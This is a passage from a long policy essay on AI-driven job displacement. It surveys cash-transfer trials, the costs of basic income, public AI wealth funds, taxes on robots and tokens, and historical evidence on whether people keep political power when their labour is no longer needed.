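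The Kenyan trial is the best evidence on how much expectations of future payments matter. By the time of the survey, adults promised 12 years of payments had received about as much money as those promised two years. Businesses seemed to have grown more in the long-term villages, but the differences were not statistically significant at the usual level. Total working hours had not fallen in either group. Alaska pays nearly every resident a permanent yearly dividend from the state's oil fund, but the amount, $1,606 in 2019, is much too small to live on. Jones and Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment but increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

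Trials with few participants also cannot show how a national programme would change wages and prices. The German pilot paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million. If every low-paid worker received €1,200 a month and some worked less, employers might have to raise wages. Higher wages would help those who stayed in work but give restaurants and warehouses another reason to buy machines. In the Kenyan villages, where everyone received money, wages for farm and construction work rose. Prices showed no clear change, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

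The main risk with training is that participants get jobs that others would have had. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested this in France by varying the share of young job seekers who received intensive help across 235 areas. Those who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. An ordinary trial would have counted the whole difference between the groups as a gain. If machines made jobs scarce everywhere, training might do even more to redistribute them and less to create new ones.

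Apart from the one in the refugee camps, these trials took place where most adults could still earn a living. Where work is available, a fall of 4.1 percentage points in employment is a real loss, because those people would have produced something and paid taxes. Under full automation, the loss of their output would hardly matter, and it would be more important to know whether people can live well for decades on money they did not earn. The Rohingya refugees, who had to live on aid and had little chance to work, are the closest to that situation, but the researchers studied them for only about two months.

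When the American payments stopped, recipients could look for more work. If their labour had no longer been worth a living wage, they would have needed someone to keep paying them.

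## Proposals for paying people whose work earns little

In his 2009 article, Clark argued that owners of capital and land, and people with skills that machines still lack, should pay to support those whose work earns too little. Critics on the right feared that this support would discourage work. In National Review, Salam partly blamed the fall in employment among less-skilled Americans on benefits that shrink as earnings rise. Someone who loses 50 cents of benefits and pays 20 cents of tax on each extra dollar keeps only 30 cents. Will Wilkinson, a libertarian writer whom Salam discusses, added that people who work less also gain less experience, so their skills fall further behind.

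Salam proposed subsidising low wages. If robots could ever do nearly everything, Salam would replace American social insurance with grants for everyone, as the political scientist Charles Murray had proposed. Salam expected people who plan ahead to do well on such grants and others to do badly.

On the left, the Daily Kos reply agreed that the rich should pay more tax but wanted the money spent on widening access to education. Baker, in The American Prospect, blamed the rules that protect professionals from competition, which suggests changing those rules instead of compensating those they harm. According to *Life After People* (2009), a blog post about the debate, the economics journalist Ryan Avent objected that computers could hurt educated workers just as much. If Avent was right, Clark's first group of taxpayers would shrink as more people needed support, and owners of capital and land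 would have to bear nearly all the cost.

Later proposals mostly give people an income, give them capital or keep them in paid work. Transfers address the lack of income from sources other than work, one of the four conditions that led to the horse's decline. Shared ownership does too, and can give people some say in the outcome if their shares carry votes. Protected employment either raises pay above the cost of living or limits the use of machines that could replace people.

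### What a basic income would cost

If a government pays *b* dollars a year to each of *N* people and national income is *Y*, it needs a tax rate of *bN*/*Y* on all income. If it taxes only capital income, it needs that rate divided by capital's share of income.

American output is about $32 trillion a year, and roughly 40 percent of it goes to owners of capital. The table uses a payment of $70 a day ($25,550 a year), which was the cost of living in the earlier examples. The first three rows use Clark's guesses about how many people might depend on public support, and the last covers every American adult.

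| People paid | Yearly cost | Tax rate on all income | Tax rate on capital income only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | $256 billion | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 20 million | $511 billion | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 100 million | $2.6 trillion | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| 270 million | $6.9 trillion | 21.6% | 53.9% |

The last column makes capital taxes look easier than they are, because it includes the roughly 16 percent of output that goes to replacing worn-out machines, buildings and software each year. Taxing that money would shrink the stock of capital. After subtracting it, capital income is only about 24 percent of output, and paying every adult would take 90 percent of that income. A tax on capital alone could support Clark's 10 or 20 million people today, but not every adult.

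These taxes would come on top of existing ones, which raise about 25 percent of American output, according to *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). But a basic income could replace some current spending. Social Security, the federal pension programme, pays the average retired worker about $24,000 a year and costs about 5 percent of output. If the basic income replaced it, the additional tax needed to pay every adult would fall from about 22 to 17 percent of output.

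The cost of a universal payment also overstates how much money it redistributes, because most people would pay some or all of it back in tax. Output per adult is about $118,500. With a flat tax of 21.6 percent, an adult with that income would pay about $25,550 and receive the same amount, so only people with lower incomes would gain.

A government can avoid collecting and returning so much money by paying only people with low incomes, but it then has to withdraw the payment as they earn more. If it withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned, the payment reaches zero at earnings of $51,100, and low earners lose half of every extra dollar even before they pay tax. Salam described this problem. It would matter less if few low earners could find work anyway.

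People might also work less. In the American cash trial, households' other income fell by 28 cents for each dollar of cash they received. If that happened nationally, the rate needed to support 100 million people would rise only from 8.0 to 8.2 percent. The taxes themselves might discourage work and investment too, an effect the trial could not measure.

If machines make the economy grow, the same payment becomes easier to afford. In this table, every adult receives $70 a day at today's prices. For simplicity, the table leaves out the cost of replacing capital.

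| Output | Labour share | Tax rate on all income | Tax rate on capital income only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as today | 60% | 21.6% | 53.9% |
| Same as today | 30% | 21.6% | 30.8% |
| Doubled | 30% | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Ten times as large | 10% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

Salam made a similar point in 2009, predicting that such grants would cost a tiny share of output in an economy where robots multiply quickly. But people tend to judge whether an income is adequate by the incomes around them, and scarce things such as city land get more expensive as a country gets richer. If the payment grew as fast as output, the rate on all income would stay at 21.6 percent.

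Existing taxes would also bring in less. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour (Ramzanali 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). Federal revenue is about 17 percent of output. If the labour share fell from 60 to 30 percent and tax rates stayed the same, revenue would drop to about 14 percent of output, and output would have to grow by 23 percent to bring in the same number of dollars. Other rich countries have the same problem because most of them tax labour more heavily than capital, according to Ieong, Saputra and colleagues in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*.

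### Giving people capital

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade imagined an automated economy in which a few very rich owners employed everyone else as servants at low wages. To prevent this, he wanted to spread private property more widely and have the state own part of the nation's capital. In *Agathotopia* (1989), he proposed that the state gradually acquire about half of the nation's capital, leave its management to private firms, and pay the income to everyone as an equal "social dividend". In the United States today, half of all capital income after replacement costs would come to about $14,000 a year for each adult.

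Alaska and Norway run funds of this kind on a smaller scale. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a fund, which was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, or over $100,000 per resident. The yearly dividend was $1,000 in 2025, and the state spends most of its other withdrawals on public services. Norway's fund invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad. It was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 per person. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, roughly $10,700 per person, through the national budget rather than by sending cheques to households.

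Both governments started with publicly owned oil. AI companies belong to private shareholders, so a government has to buy or take their shares. If the American government borrowed $7 trillion at 4 percent and earned 7 percent on shares, it would gain $210 billion a year after interest, or about $600 per person, but taxpayers would bear the loss if the shares fell.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales to hand over half of their shares, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The fund would hold an estimated $7 trillion. A first dividend of 5 percent of the fund would pay about $1,000 a person, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). Paying every adult $70 a day at the same rate would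 require a fund about 20 times as large, equal to roughly three-quarters of the net worth of all American households.

Even the $7 trillion estimate depends on which companies the bill covers. It implies that those companies are worth $14 trillion in total, about 16 times OpenAI's $850 billion valuation in June 2026. Some accounts say the bill applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the estimate must include much larger technology companies. The leading AI developers also made no profit, so a fund that owned mainly their shares would have to sell shares to pay a dividend.

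Korinek and Lockwood favour public shareholdings because they work as insurance. A public fund would earn little if AI disappointed, but people would still have jobs, and it would earn more if AI replaced workers, when people would need the money. This works only if the fund owns shares in the companies that end up with the profits. The United States had more than 180 tractor makers in 1921 and about 40 by 1930, so a fund that had invested in a few of them could easily have missed out on the tractor's success. A fund that holds shares across the whole economy is safer, since it also gains when AI makes other firms more profitable.

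A one-time levy on existing shares appeals to economists because it can't discourage people from building companies that already exist. That holds only if investors believe the levy will never be repeated. If the government took half of OpenAI, an entrepreneur might start the next company abroad. The Congressional Research Service also warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the Sanders levy as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

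Another way to spread ownership is to give each person an investment account. A 2025 federal law puts $1,000 into one for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a real return of 5 percent, that grows to about $2,400 by age 18, enough to pay about $100 a year from then on without shrinking. Anthropic (2026) proposed extending the accounts to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and funding some of them with shares in AI companies. The company concedes that they would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. In an emergency, poor people are also more likely to use up an account they can sell or draw on than any other form of ownership. A public fund avoids this because nobody can sell their share.

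### Keeping people in paid work

A guaranteed job at $15 an hour costs $30,000 a year in wages. Giving one to 10 million people would cost $300 billion, nearly 1 percent of American output, plus supervision and materials, minus the value of what they produce. In August 2026 Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill that would tax AI companies to pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The tax would rise automatically with unemployment (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). But the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so the tax could stay low even as many gave up.

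Leontief wanted to share out the remaining work through shorter hours. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested trials of a four-day week without loss of pay, in a policy paper that The Decoder summarises. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 turns ten jobs into twelve and a half if employers still want the same number of hours. But keeping weekly pay the same makes each hour 25 percent more expensive, which gives employers another reason to buy machines unless people get as much done in four days as in five. Office workers might manage that, but a cashier or a carer who has to be present for every hour probably can't.

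France cut its standard working week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000. Officials estimated that the reform created about 350,000 jobs, but the government cut employers' payroll taxes at the same time, and economists still disagree about which change created the jobs.

Limits on automation protect workers more directly. In 2025 American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts ratified a contract that rules out fully automated terminals until 2030. They could win this because they can close the ports. Cleaners and kitchen hands have much less bargaining power and would probably need a law to get similar protection.

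Such a law has a cost that doesn't appear in any budget. If a supermarket has to employ a cashier for $30,000 a year instead of using a machine that costs $5,000, its customers or owners pay the extra $25,000. For almost the same money, the cashier could receive the cash payment in the table and have the whole working week free. Korinek and Juelfs, cited by Korinek and Lockwood, find that making transfers depend on work is worthwhile only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as a daily routine, or benefits for others, such as political stability. The experiments with refugees and unemployed Austrians suggest that some of these benefits are real.

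Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, includes several milder measures:

- Tax credits for firms that move staff into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. The company admits that these can attract fraud and keep unproductive firms alive.
- Wage insurance, which temporarily makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A recent American study found that it paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher taxes, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.
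- Rules to slow the pace of displacement if unemployment approaches 10 percent. They would have to cover every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose its customers to the others.

Wage insurance pays little to people who were already badly paid. If it covers half the loss, someone whose pay falls from $200 a day to $100 gets $50 a day, while someone whose pay falls from $80 to $70 gets $5. Slowing displacement could give people time to retrain or retire, but it cannot make their work valuable again. Wartime limits on tractor production, for example, did not stop tractors from replacing American farm horses.

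### What to tax when wages shrink

Governments cannot replace lost revenue just by raising taxes on wages. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most a government can raise from them, as a share of output, is

(labour share) ÷ (1 + *ε* × labour share)

where *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their work when their take-home pay falls. With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, and 26 percent when it is 30 percent. That is about what the United States raises from all taxes now, but collecting it would take a tax rate of 87 percent on wages. When the labour share is 10 percent, the maximum is less than 10 percent of output.

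Korinek and Lockwood would rely on taxing consumption instead, as long as people still do most of the consuming. A 25 percent tax on purchases has the same effect on a worker as a 20 percent tax on wages, since $100 of earnings buys $80 worth of goods under either tax. It also cuts the purchasing power of existing wealth by a fifth, which a wage tax does not. A tax on the return from capital discourages saving, so people build fewer machines and the economy produces less. A consumption tax avoids this because people who delay spending pay the same rate later.

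The main drawback of a consumption tax is that people who live on transfers pay it too. With a 25 percent tax, a payment of $25,550 buys only $20,440 worth of goods, so the government would have to raise the payment to keep people above the cost of living. An unexpected tax would also burden pensioners who had already paid income tax on their savings.

Taxes on land and other things that nobody can produce more of do not have this problem, because the land stays where it is whatever the tax. They raise little today. If owners of scarce resources received 10 percent of national income, as in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, an 80 percent tax on that income would raise 8 percent of output, enough to pay Clark's 100 million people $70 a day. The same reasoning applies to monopoly profits, although tax officials may find it hard to tell these from ordinary rewards for taking risks.

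Consumption taxes would fail if AI systems, or a few owners who already had everything they wanted, kept reinvesting nearly all their income. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood compare AI's capital to a growing tree and ask how much of it people should harvest each year. Their simplest version gives about 4 percent, a common estimate of how much people prefer consumption now to consumption a year later. Other reasonable assumptions give about 11 percent.

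Suppose AI systems own $100 trillion of capital that grows 20 percent a year before tax. A 4 percent tax on this capital, collected after each year's growth, raises $4.8 trillion in the first year, or about $17,800 per American adult. An 11 percent tax raises $13.2 trillion, or $48,900 per adult. But the lower tax leaves more capital to grow, so it raises more per year from the fifteenth year on. Choosing a rate therefore means weighing the needs of people who need an income now against those of people who will need one later. The model assumes that the government can still collect the tax from whoever controls the machines.

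### Taxing robots and computing power

The best argument for taxing machines is that governments already favour them. Suppose a worker earns $30,000 and a machine could do the same job for $31,000. The worker is cheaper before tax, but an American employer also pays payroll taxes of 7.65 percent. These raise the worker's cost to about $32,300, so the firm buys the machine. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25 percent or more and equipment and software at about 5 percent. Taxing the two more equally would remove a reason to replace people without penalising machines that are cheaper even before tax.

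Taxing robots more heavily than other inputs conflicts with a well-known result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that governments should generally tax what people consume and leave firms free to produce it in the cheapest way. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found an exception in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, robots replace people in routine jobs and make people in other jobs more productive. The government can tax incomes but cannot pay people according to their occupation. A robot tax raises pay in routine jobs relative to other jobs, which leaves less inequality for the income tax to reduce.

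A tax on robots helps older workers who can no longer change occupation, but it also makes routine jobs more attractive to young people who could learn something else. The best policy in the model is therefore to tax robots until today's routine workers retire. The tax works only by supporting wages, so it does nothing for people whom machines have already replaced completely. If some people in every generation cannot learn other work, ending the tax is harder to justify, but transfers would probably help them more.

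In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning derived a more general formula, in which the best tax on robots depends on how much one more robot changes the pay of rich and poor workers. Using Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on American factories, they put the tax between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's price. The best rate may fall even as automation spreads and inequality grows, because it depends on the effect of the next robot rather than the total effect of all robots so far.

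A tax of this size would raise little money. The United States has about 400,000 industrial robots. If each cost $100,000, a one-time 3.7 percent tax on all of them would raise about $1.5 billion, less than 1 percent of the yearly cost of supporting 10 million people. The tax would instead be meant to slow the replacement of workers, or to encourage engineers to design machines that complement workers.

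Taxes on AI software have a larger potential base. The House bill would tax the value of tokens (the small pieces of text and other data that AI models process) or revenue from AI services, whichever brings in more. The rates start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue while unemployment is 5 percent or less. If taxable sales were $200 billion a year, a 3 percent tax would raise $6 billion, enough for 200,000 guaranteed jobs at $30,000 each.

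Taxing the value of tokens is better than charging a fixed amount for each one. A charge of $1 per million tokens is a 10 percent tax when a million tokens cost $10, but a 130 percent tax if the price falls 13-fold. However, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist who heads the American Action Forum, doubts that officials could define a token or count robots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). For example, a factory could join ten robot arms together and report them as one robot.

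Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI tokens that households buy and exempt those that firms use to make other things. The exemption avoids discouraging production, but it also covers the AI that replaces a firm's staff, which supporters of the tax most want to tax.

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that AI often makes workers more productive, and that a tax on computing power cannot distinguish this kind of AI from the kind that replaces them. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, object to any fixed policy, including existing tax breaks for AI hardware, because it commits to one answer before anyone knows which is right. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, opposes designing taxes for extreme scenarios but supports a shift toward taxing consumption. Korinek and Lockwood support the same shift, though they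 reached that conclusion by considering one of those scenarios.

### Capital that can leave

Taxes on capital work less well when the capital can move. Suppose investors can earn 5 percent after tax abroad. If their own country takes half the return, they will invest at home only in projects that earn at least 10 percent before tax, and build the rest abroad. Large countries with valuable customers can tax more before investment moves abroad. Countries can also agree on a minimum tax, as more than 130 did in 2021, when they set a rate of 15 percent for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted American groups from its main provisions.

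Consumption taxes avoid much of this problem because they depend on where the customer lives. *Token Taxes*, a paper on the Oxford Martin School's website, recommends charging the tax where people use AI, wherever the company keeps its computers. This would let a country without data centres tax the AI its residents buy.

A tax on foreign AI services might not raise much in a poor country. Suppose a country's 50 million adults produce $250 billion a year and spend $10 billion on foreign AI services. A 20 percent tax on that spending raises $2 billion, or about 11 cents a day for each adult. If foreign machines also took over the country's export industries, its residents would have less to spend on anything, including AI.

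Norway avoids depending on its own economy by owning shares in foreign companies, which it bought with oil revenue. A poor country without oil or similar exports would have to save out of low incomes or receive the capital from abroad. The Marshall Islands received capital from abroad. Since November 2025, its government has paid resident citizens about $200 every three months from a trust fund that the United States helped finance, partly as compensation for nuclear tests there.

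The sums that would help the poorest people are small for rich countries. Paying 75 cents a day, as in the Kenyan trial, to the roughly 800 million people whom the World Bank classes as extremely poor would cost $219 billion a year, about 0.2 percent of world output. Delivering the money would be harder, since only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection, according to Anthropic's framework. Voters in rich countries would also have to agree to keep supporting people who cannot vote in their elections.

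### Which proposals are law

Most of these ideas were still proposals in the autumn of 2026. The table lists the main American ones that involve money for workers or the public.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal investment accounts | $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028 | Law since July 2025 |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | Takes half the shares of large AI companies and pays dividends | Introduced in June 2026; no co-sponsors by late September |
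| House bill (Casar, Jacobs and Foushee) | Taxes AI tokens or revenue to pay for jobs | Introduced in August 2026 |
| AI Horizon Fund (Senator Mark Kelly) | Taxes AI use, digital advertising and AI firms' excess profits to pay for training and unemployment benefits | Introduced in September 2026; no co-sponsors at the time |
| Training tax credit (Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler) | Refunds 30 percent of firms' AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee | Proposed in 2026 |
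| Public stakes in AI companies (President Donald Trump) | Not specified | Under discussion; no details public by July 2026 |

Kelly's bill would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which the fund would later repay. It would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of earlier wages for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $80 a day would get a minimum of $60, which is less than the $70 cost of living, and people who have never found a job would usually get nothing. Anthropic's framework would partly address this with monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out and to new jobseekers who cannot find work, but only once unemployment reaches about 10 percent.

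Other countries have changed taxes on machines only slightly. In 2017 South Korea reduced a tax break for firms that invest in automation, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax. American tax law still mostly encourages investment in AI. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. That sum would pay about 2.9 million people $70 a day for a year, if the companies kept investing and earning as much without the tax breaks.

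The AI companies' own proposals are not binding. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital gains at the top and possible taxes on automated labour. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that governments might need to fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). When Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes and public shareholdings that members of Congress had proposed, neither answered.

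## Political power when labour is no longer needed

Leontief expected people to fare better than horses because people can vote. In a stronger version of his argument, people can also own property and organise, so a democracy rich enough to support everyone would never abandon those it no longer needs as workers.

### Pensioners and other people outside work

Rich democracies already support millions of people who do little paid work. Public pensions cost these countries about 8 percent of output on average, and about 16 percent in Italy. The United States also spends nearly 4 percent of output on Medicare, its health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Pensioners don't have to work for this money, and they vote in large numbers. Census Bureau figures show that about 75 percent of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with 48 percent of those aged 18 to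 24.

Other people outside work have done much worse. In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash benefit for poor families with a programme that set time limits and required most parents to work. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that favours more generous benefits, cash assistance reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children in 1996 and 21 in 2020. Congress left Social Security almost untouched over the same period. Poor people abroad, who have no vote in rich countries, get even less. Rich countries spend about 0.3 percent of their income on foreign aid.

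Voting probably explains part of this difference. About half of Americans whose education ended with high school voted in 2024, compared with more than three-quarters of those with degrees. Pensioners also have an advantage because nearly everyone expects to become one, and most paid in for decades and feel entitled to the money. Support for displaced workers might become as popular as pensions if AI threatened most people's jobs, but the 1996 reform may be a better guide if it threatened only the jobs of cleaners and kitchen hands.

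Governments also pay pensions where elections hardly matter. In a 2004 comparison of countries, the economists Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin found that dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as democracies with similar incomes and age structures. But all these governments still depended on workers, who expected to grow old themselves. We therefore can't tell from their pension spending how a government would behave if it needed almost nobody's work.

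### The argument that states must need their people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money, through taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and govern badly. If AI did all the work, its owners and the governments that taxed them could get rich without a productive population, as the rulers of resource-rich countries can.

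Schooling is one example of how the incentive would change. Suppose a year of schooling costs the government $10,000 and raises a pupil's later pay by $2,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $24,000. If machines do all the work, the schooling raises nobody's pay and the government gets nothing back. Parents might still prefer human teachers, as Drago and Laine point out, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to employ them.

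A government could pay for schools anyway, because voters want them or because its leaders care about children. Drago and Laine reply that a country that taxes AI heavily to support its people may fall behind a rival that spends the money on more machines or weapons. In their example from the ancient world, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron later let rulers arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

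*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. People influence these institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, but also because the institutions cannot run without them. Tax offices rely on most people paying voluntarily, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. In October 1989 the East German authorities prepared to use force against protesters in Leipzig, but about 70,000 people marched and the police let them pass, a month before the Berlin Wall opened. Automated surveillance and weapons would give a government less reason to fear that its own forces might refuse orders.

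Elections might continue in this future but matter less. Politicians could rely on AI for advice, drafting laws and even explaining what the law is, until voters had little influence over what the government did. People living on government payments could also become more dependent, because the government would have leverage over them and they would no longer have the leverage that comes from paying tax. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. They suggest limits on AI's authority and ownership of assets, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They concede, however, that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear.

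David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". History gives many reasons to doubt this. American planters needed the people they enslaved, so they used violence to stop them from leaving. Being needed helps workers when they can also quit, strike or vote. Workers who have these rights would still lose power if they lost their economic value, because a strike doesn't hurt an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

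### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply posted online as rough notes, questions whether people as a whole would lose control. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned and kept their own money, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people. The reply accepts that power could become extremely concentrated, but questions why the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves be pushed aside if their AI systems did what they wanted and told them the truth. It also argues that people would have time to respond, because the change would be gradual.

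This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little reassurance to workers with few marketable skills. They own almost no capital and do not run governments or AI companies, so they would be among the first to lose influence in either version. Gradual change also helps them less than it helps the powerful, because they would have to respond while their bargaining power was falling.

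*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, gives the simpler answer that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true under current law, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that these rights might no longer work once governments had less reason to respect them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such forecasts treat the public as onlookers. People organise when they think a technology threatens them, whether or not they are right about its effects. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and Jedlička expects more resistance because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be well placed to organise. People whose jobs or investments depend on AI might organise to support it. Jedlička also expects results to vary by place, with the European Union's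 labour protections and welfare states reducing the harm.

People would probably organise to resist, but they might not succeed. Professionals could also win protection only for themselves, as the dockworkers did, and leave cleaners no better off.

### Why elites extended the vote

Political history offers a test of whether rulers share power because they need people's work. In Britain, Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although most existing voters were much richer than the new ones. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite did this to prevent a revolution. The elite could have offered money instead, but people would not have believed a promise to keep paying once the danger had passed.

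Suppose a serious threat of revolution arises one year in ten. If the elite pays the poor $100 only in the year of the threat, they receive $100 over the decade. If the poor have the vote, they can tax the rich and receive $100 every year, or $1,000 over the decade. If a revolution would destroy a lot of wealth but still be worth $500 to the poor, they would reject the temporary payment and accept the vote. If the threat never went away, the elite would have to keep paying, and the poor could believe its promises even without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

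British taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, although the First World War accounts for some of that. Income inequality also fell after the reforms. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person has all the income, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871 and then fell to 0.443 in 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of this fall to a growing number of skilled workers. They accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class contributed to wider voting rights, but consider the threat of revolution the main cause.

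In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues summarise several tests of this theory. Between 1820 and 1938, a revolution somewhere in Europe raised by 75 percent the odds that a neighbouring country would extend the vote, which would turn a 10 percent chance of reform into about 16 percent. In sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, droughts that led to riots raised the chance of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points, assuming that droughts affected politics only through riots.

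Their British study concerns the Swing riots against threshing machines. Places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. Aidt and colleagues estimate that without the riots, reformers would not have won the majority that passed the Reform Act of 1832. So workers displaced by machines, most of whom could not vote, helped to change the political system. They gained little from the change, since most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

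The economist Roger Congleton disagrees with this account. He points out that governments almost always passed such reforms under existing constitutional rules, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing. Aidt and colleagues reply that reform depends on the threat of revolt, which can work even if no revolt happens. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove.

Evidence from war supports Drago and Laine's view better. About 40 percent of British men could not vote before the First World War. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all of them in 1918, after millions had served in the army.

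In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor have power because they can revolt, not because the elite needs their work. If the model is right, automating jobs would do less political damage than automating the police and the army. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, because they are harder to exclude after they have formed parties. If so, existing voters would keep the vote even under a government that no longer feared them, but people in dictatorships might never get it.

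The right to vote has failed to protect people before. Around 1900, southern US states took the vote from most Black men through literacy tests, poll taxes and violence. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Landowners still needed these men's labour, but neither that need nor the right to vote protected them once the federal government had stopped enforcing their rights.

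### Oil money and democracy

The governments of oil states depend least on their people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that these countries might have been undemocratic even without oil. They followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only around 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries and begun to keep most of the profit.

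If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. These currently go to private companies, so a government would have to tax them or take shares in the companies before it could fund itself from them. Until then, the companies might have more influence over the government than oil companies have over a ruler who owns the oil.

Drago and Laine give several examples of how differently oil states have turned out. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each, a single autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI tokens, therefore exaggerates when it lists Oman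 among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to threats to the regime. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the south when he came to power, and built schools and clinics partly to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion could protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect a rebellion early and defeat it with drones. A ruler who gives benefits out of fear can also withdraw them when the fear passes.

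Norway did well without any such threat. When it found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with working courts, a critical press and little corruption. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Countries that were already democratic probably differ because of who controls the money when it arrives. A dictator can spend it on supporters and police without asking anyone. In a democracy, every party expects to lose some elections, so each has a reason to accept rules that stop the others from taking the money. Journalists and judges already have some independence and can expose anyone who breaks those rules. On this evidence, today's established democracies have a better chance than autocracies of sharing the income from machines.

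Drago and Laine suggest looking for signs of the intelligence curse in the sources of a government's revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil provides about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia and 30 percent in Norway, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from natural resources but treat their people very differently, so the source of revenue predicts little unless one also knows how the country is governed.

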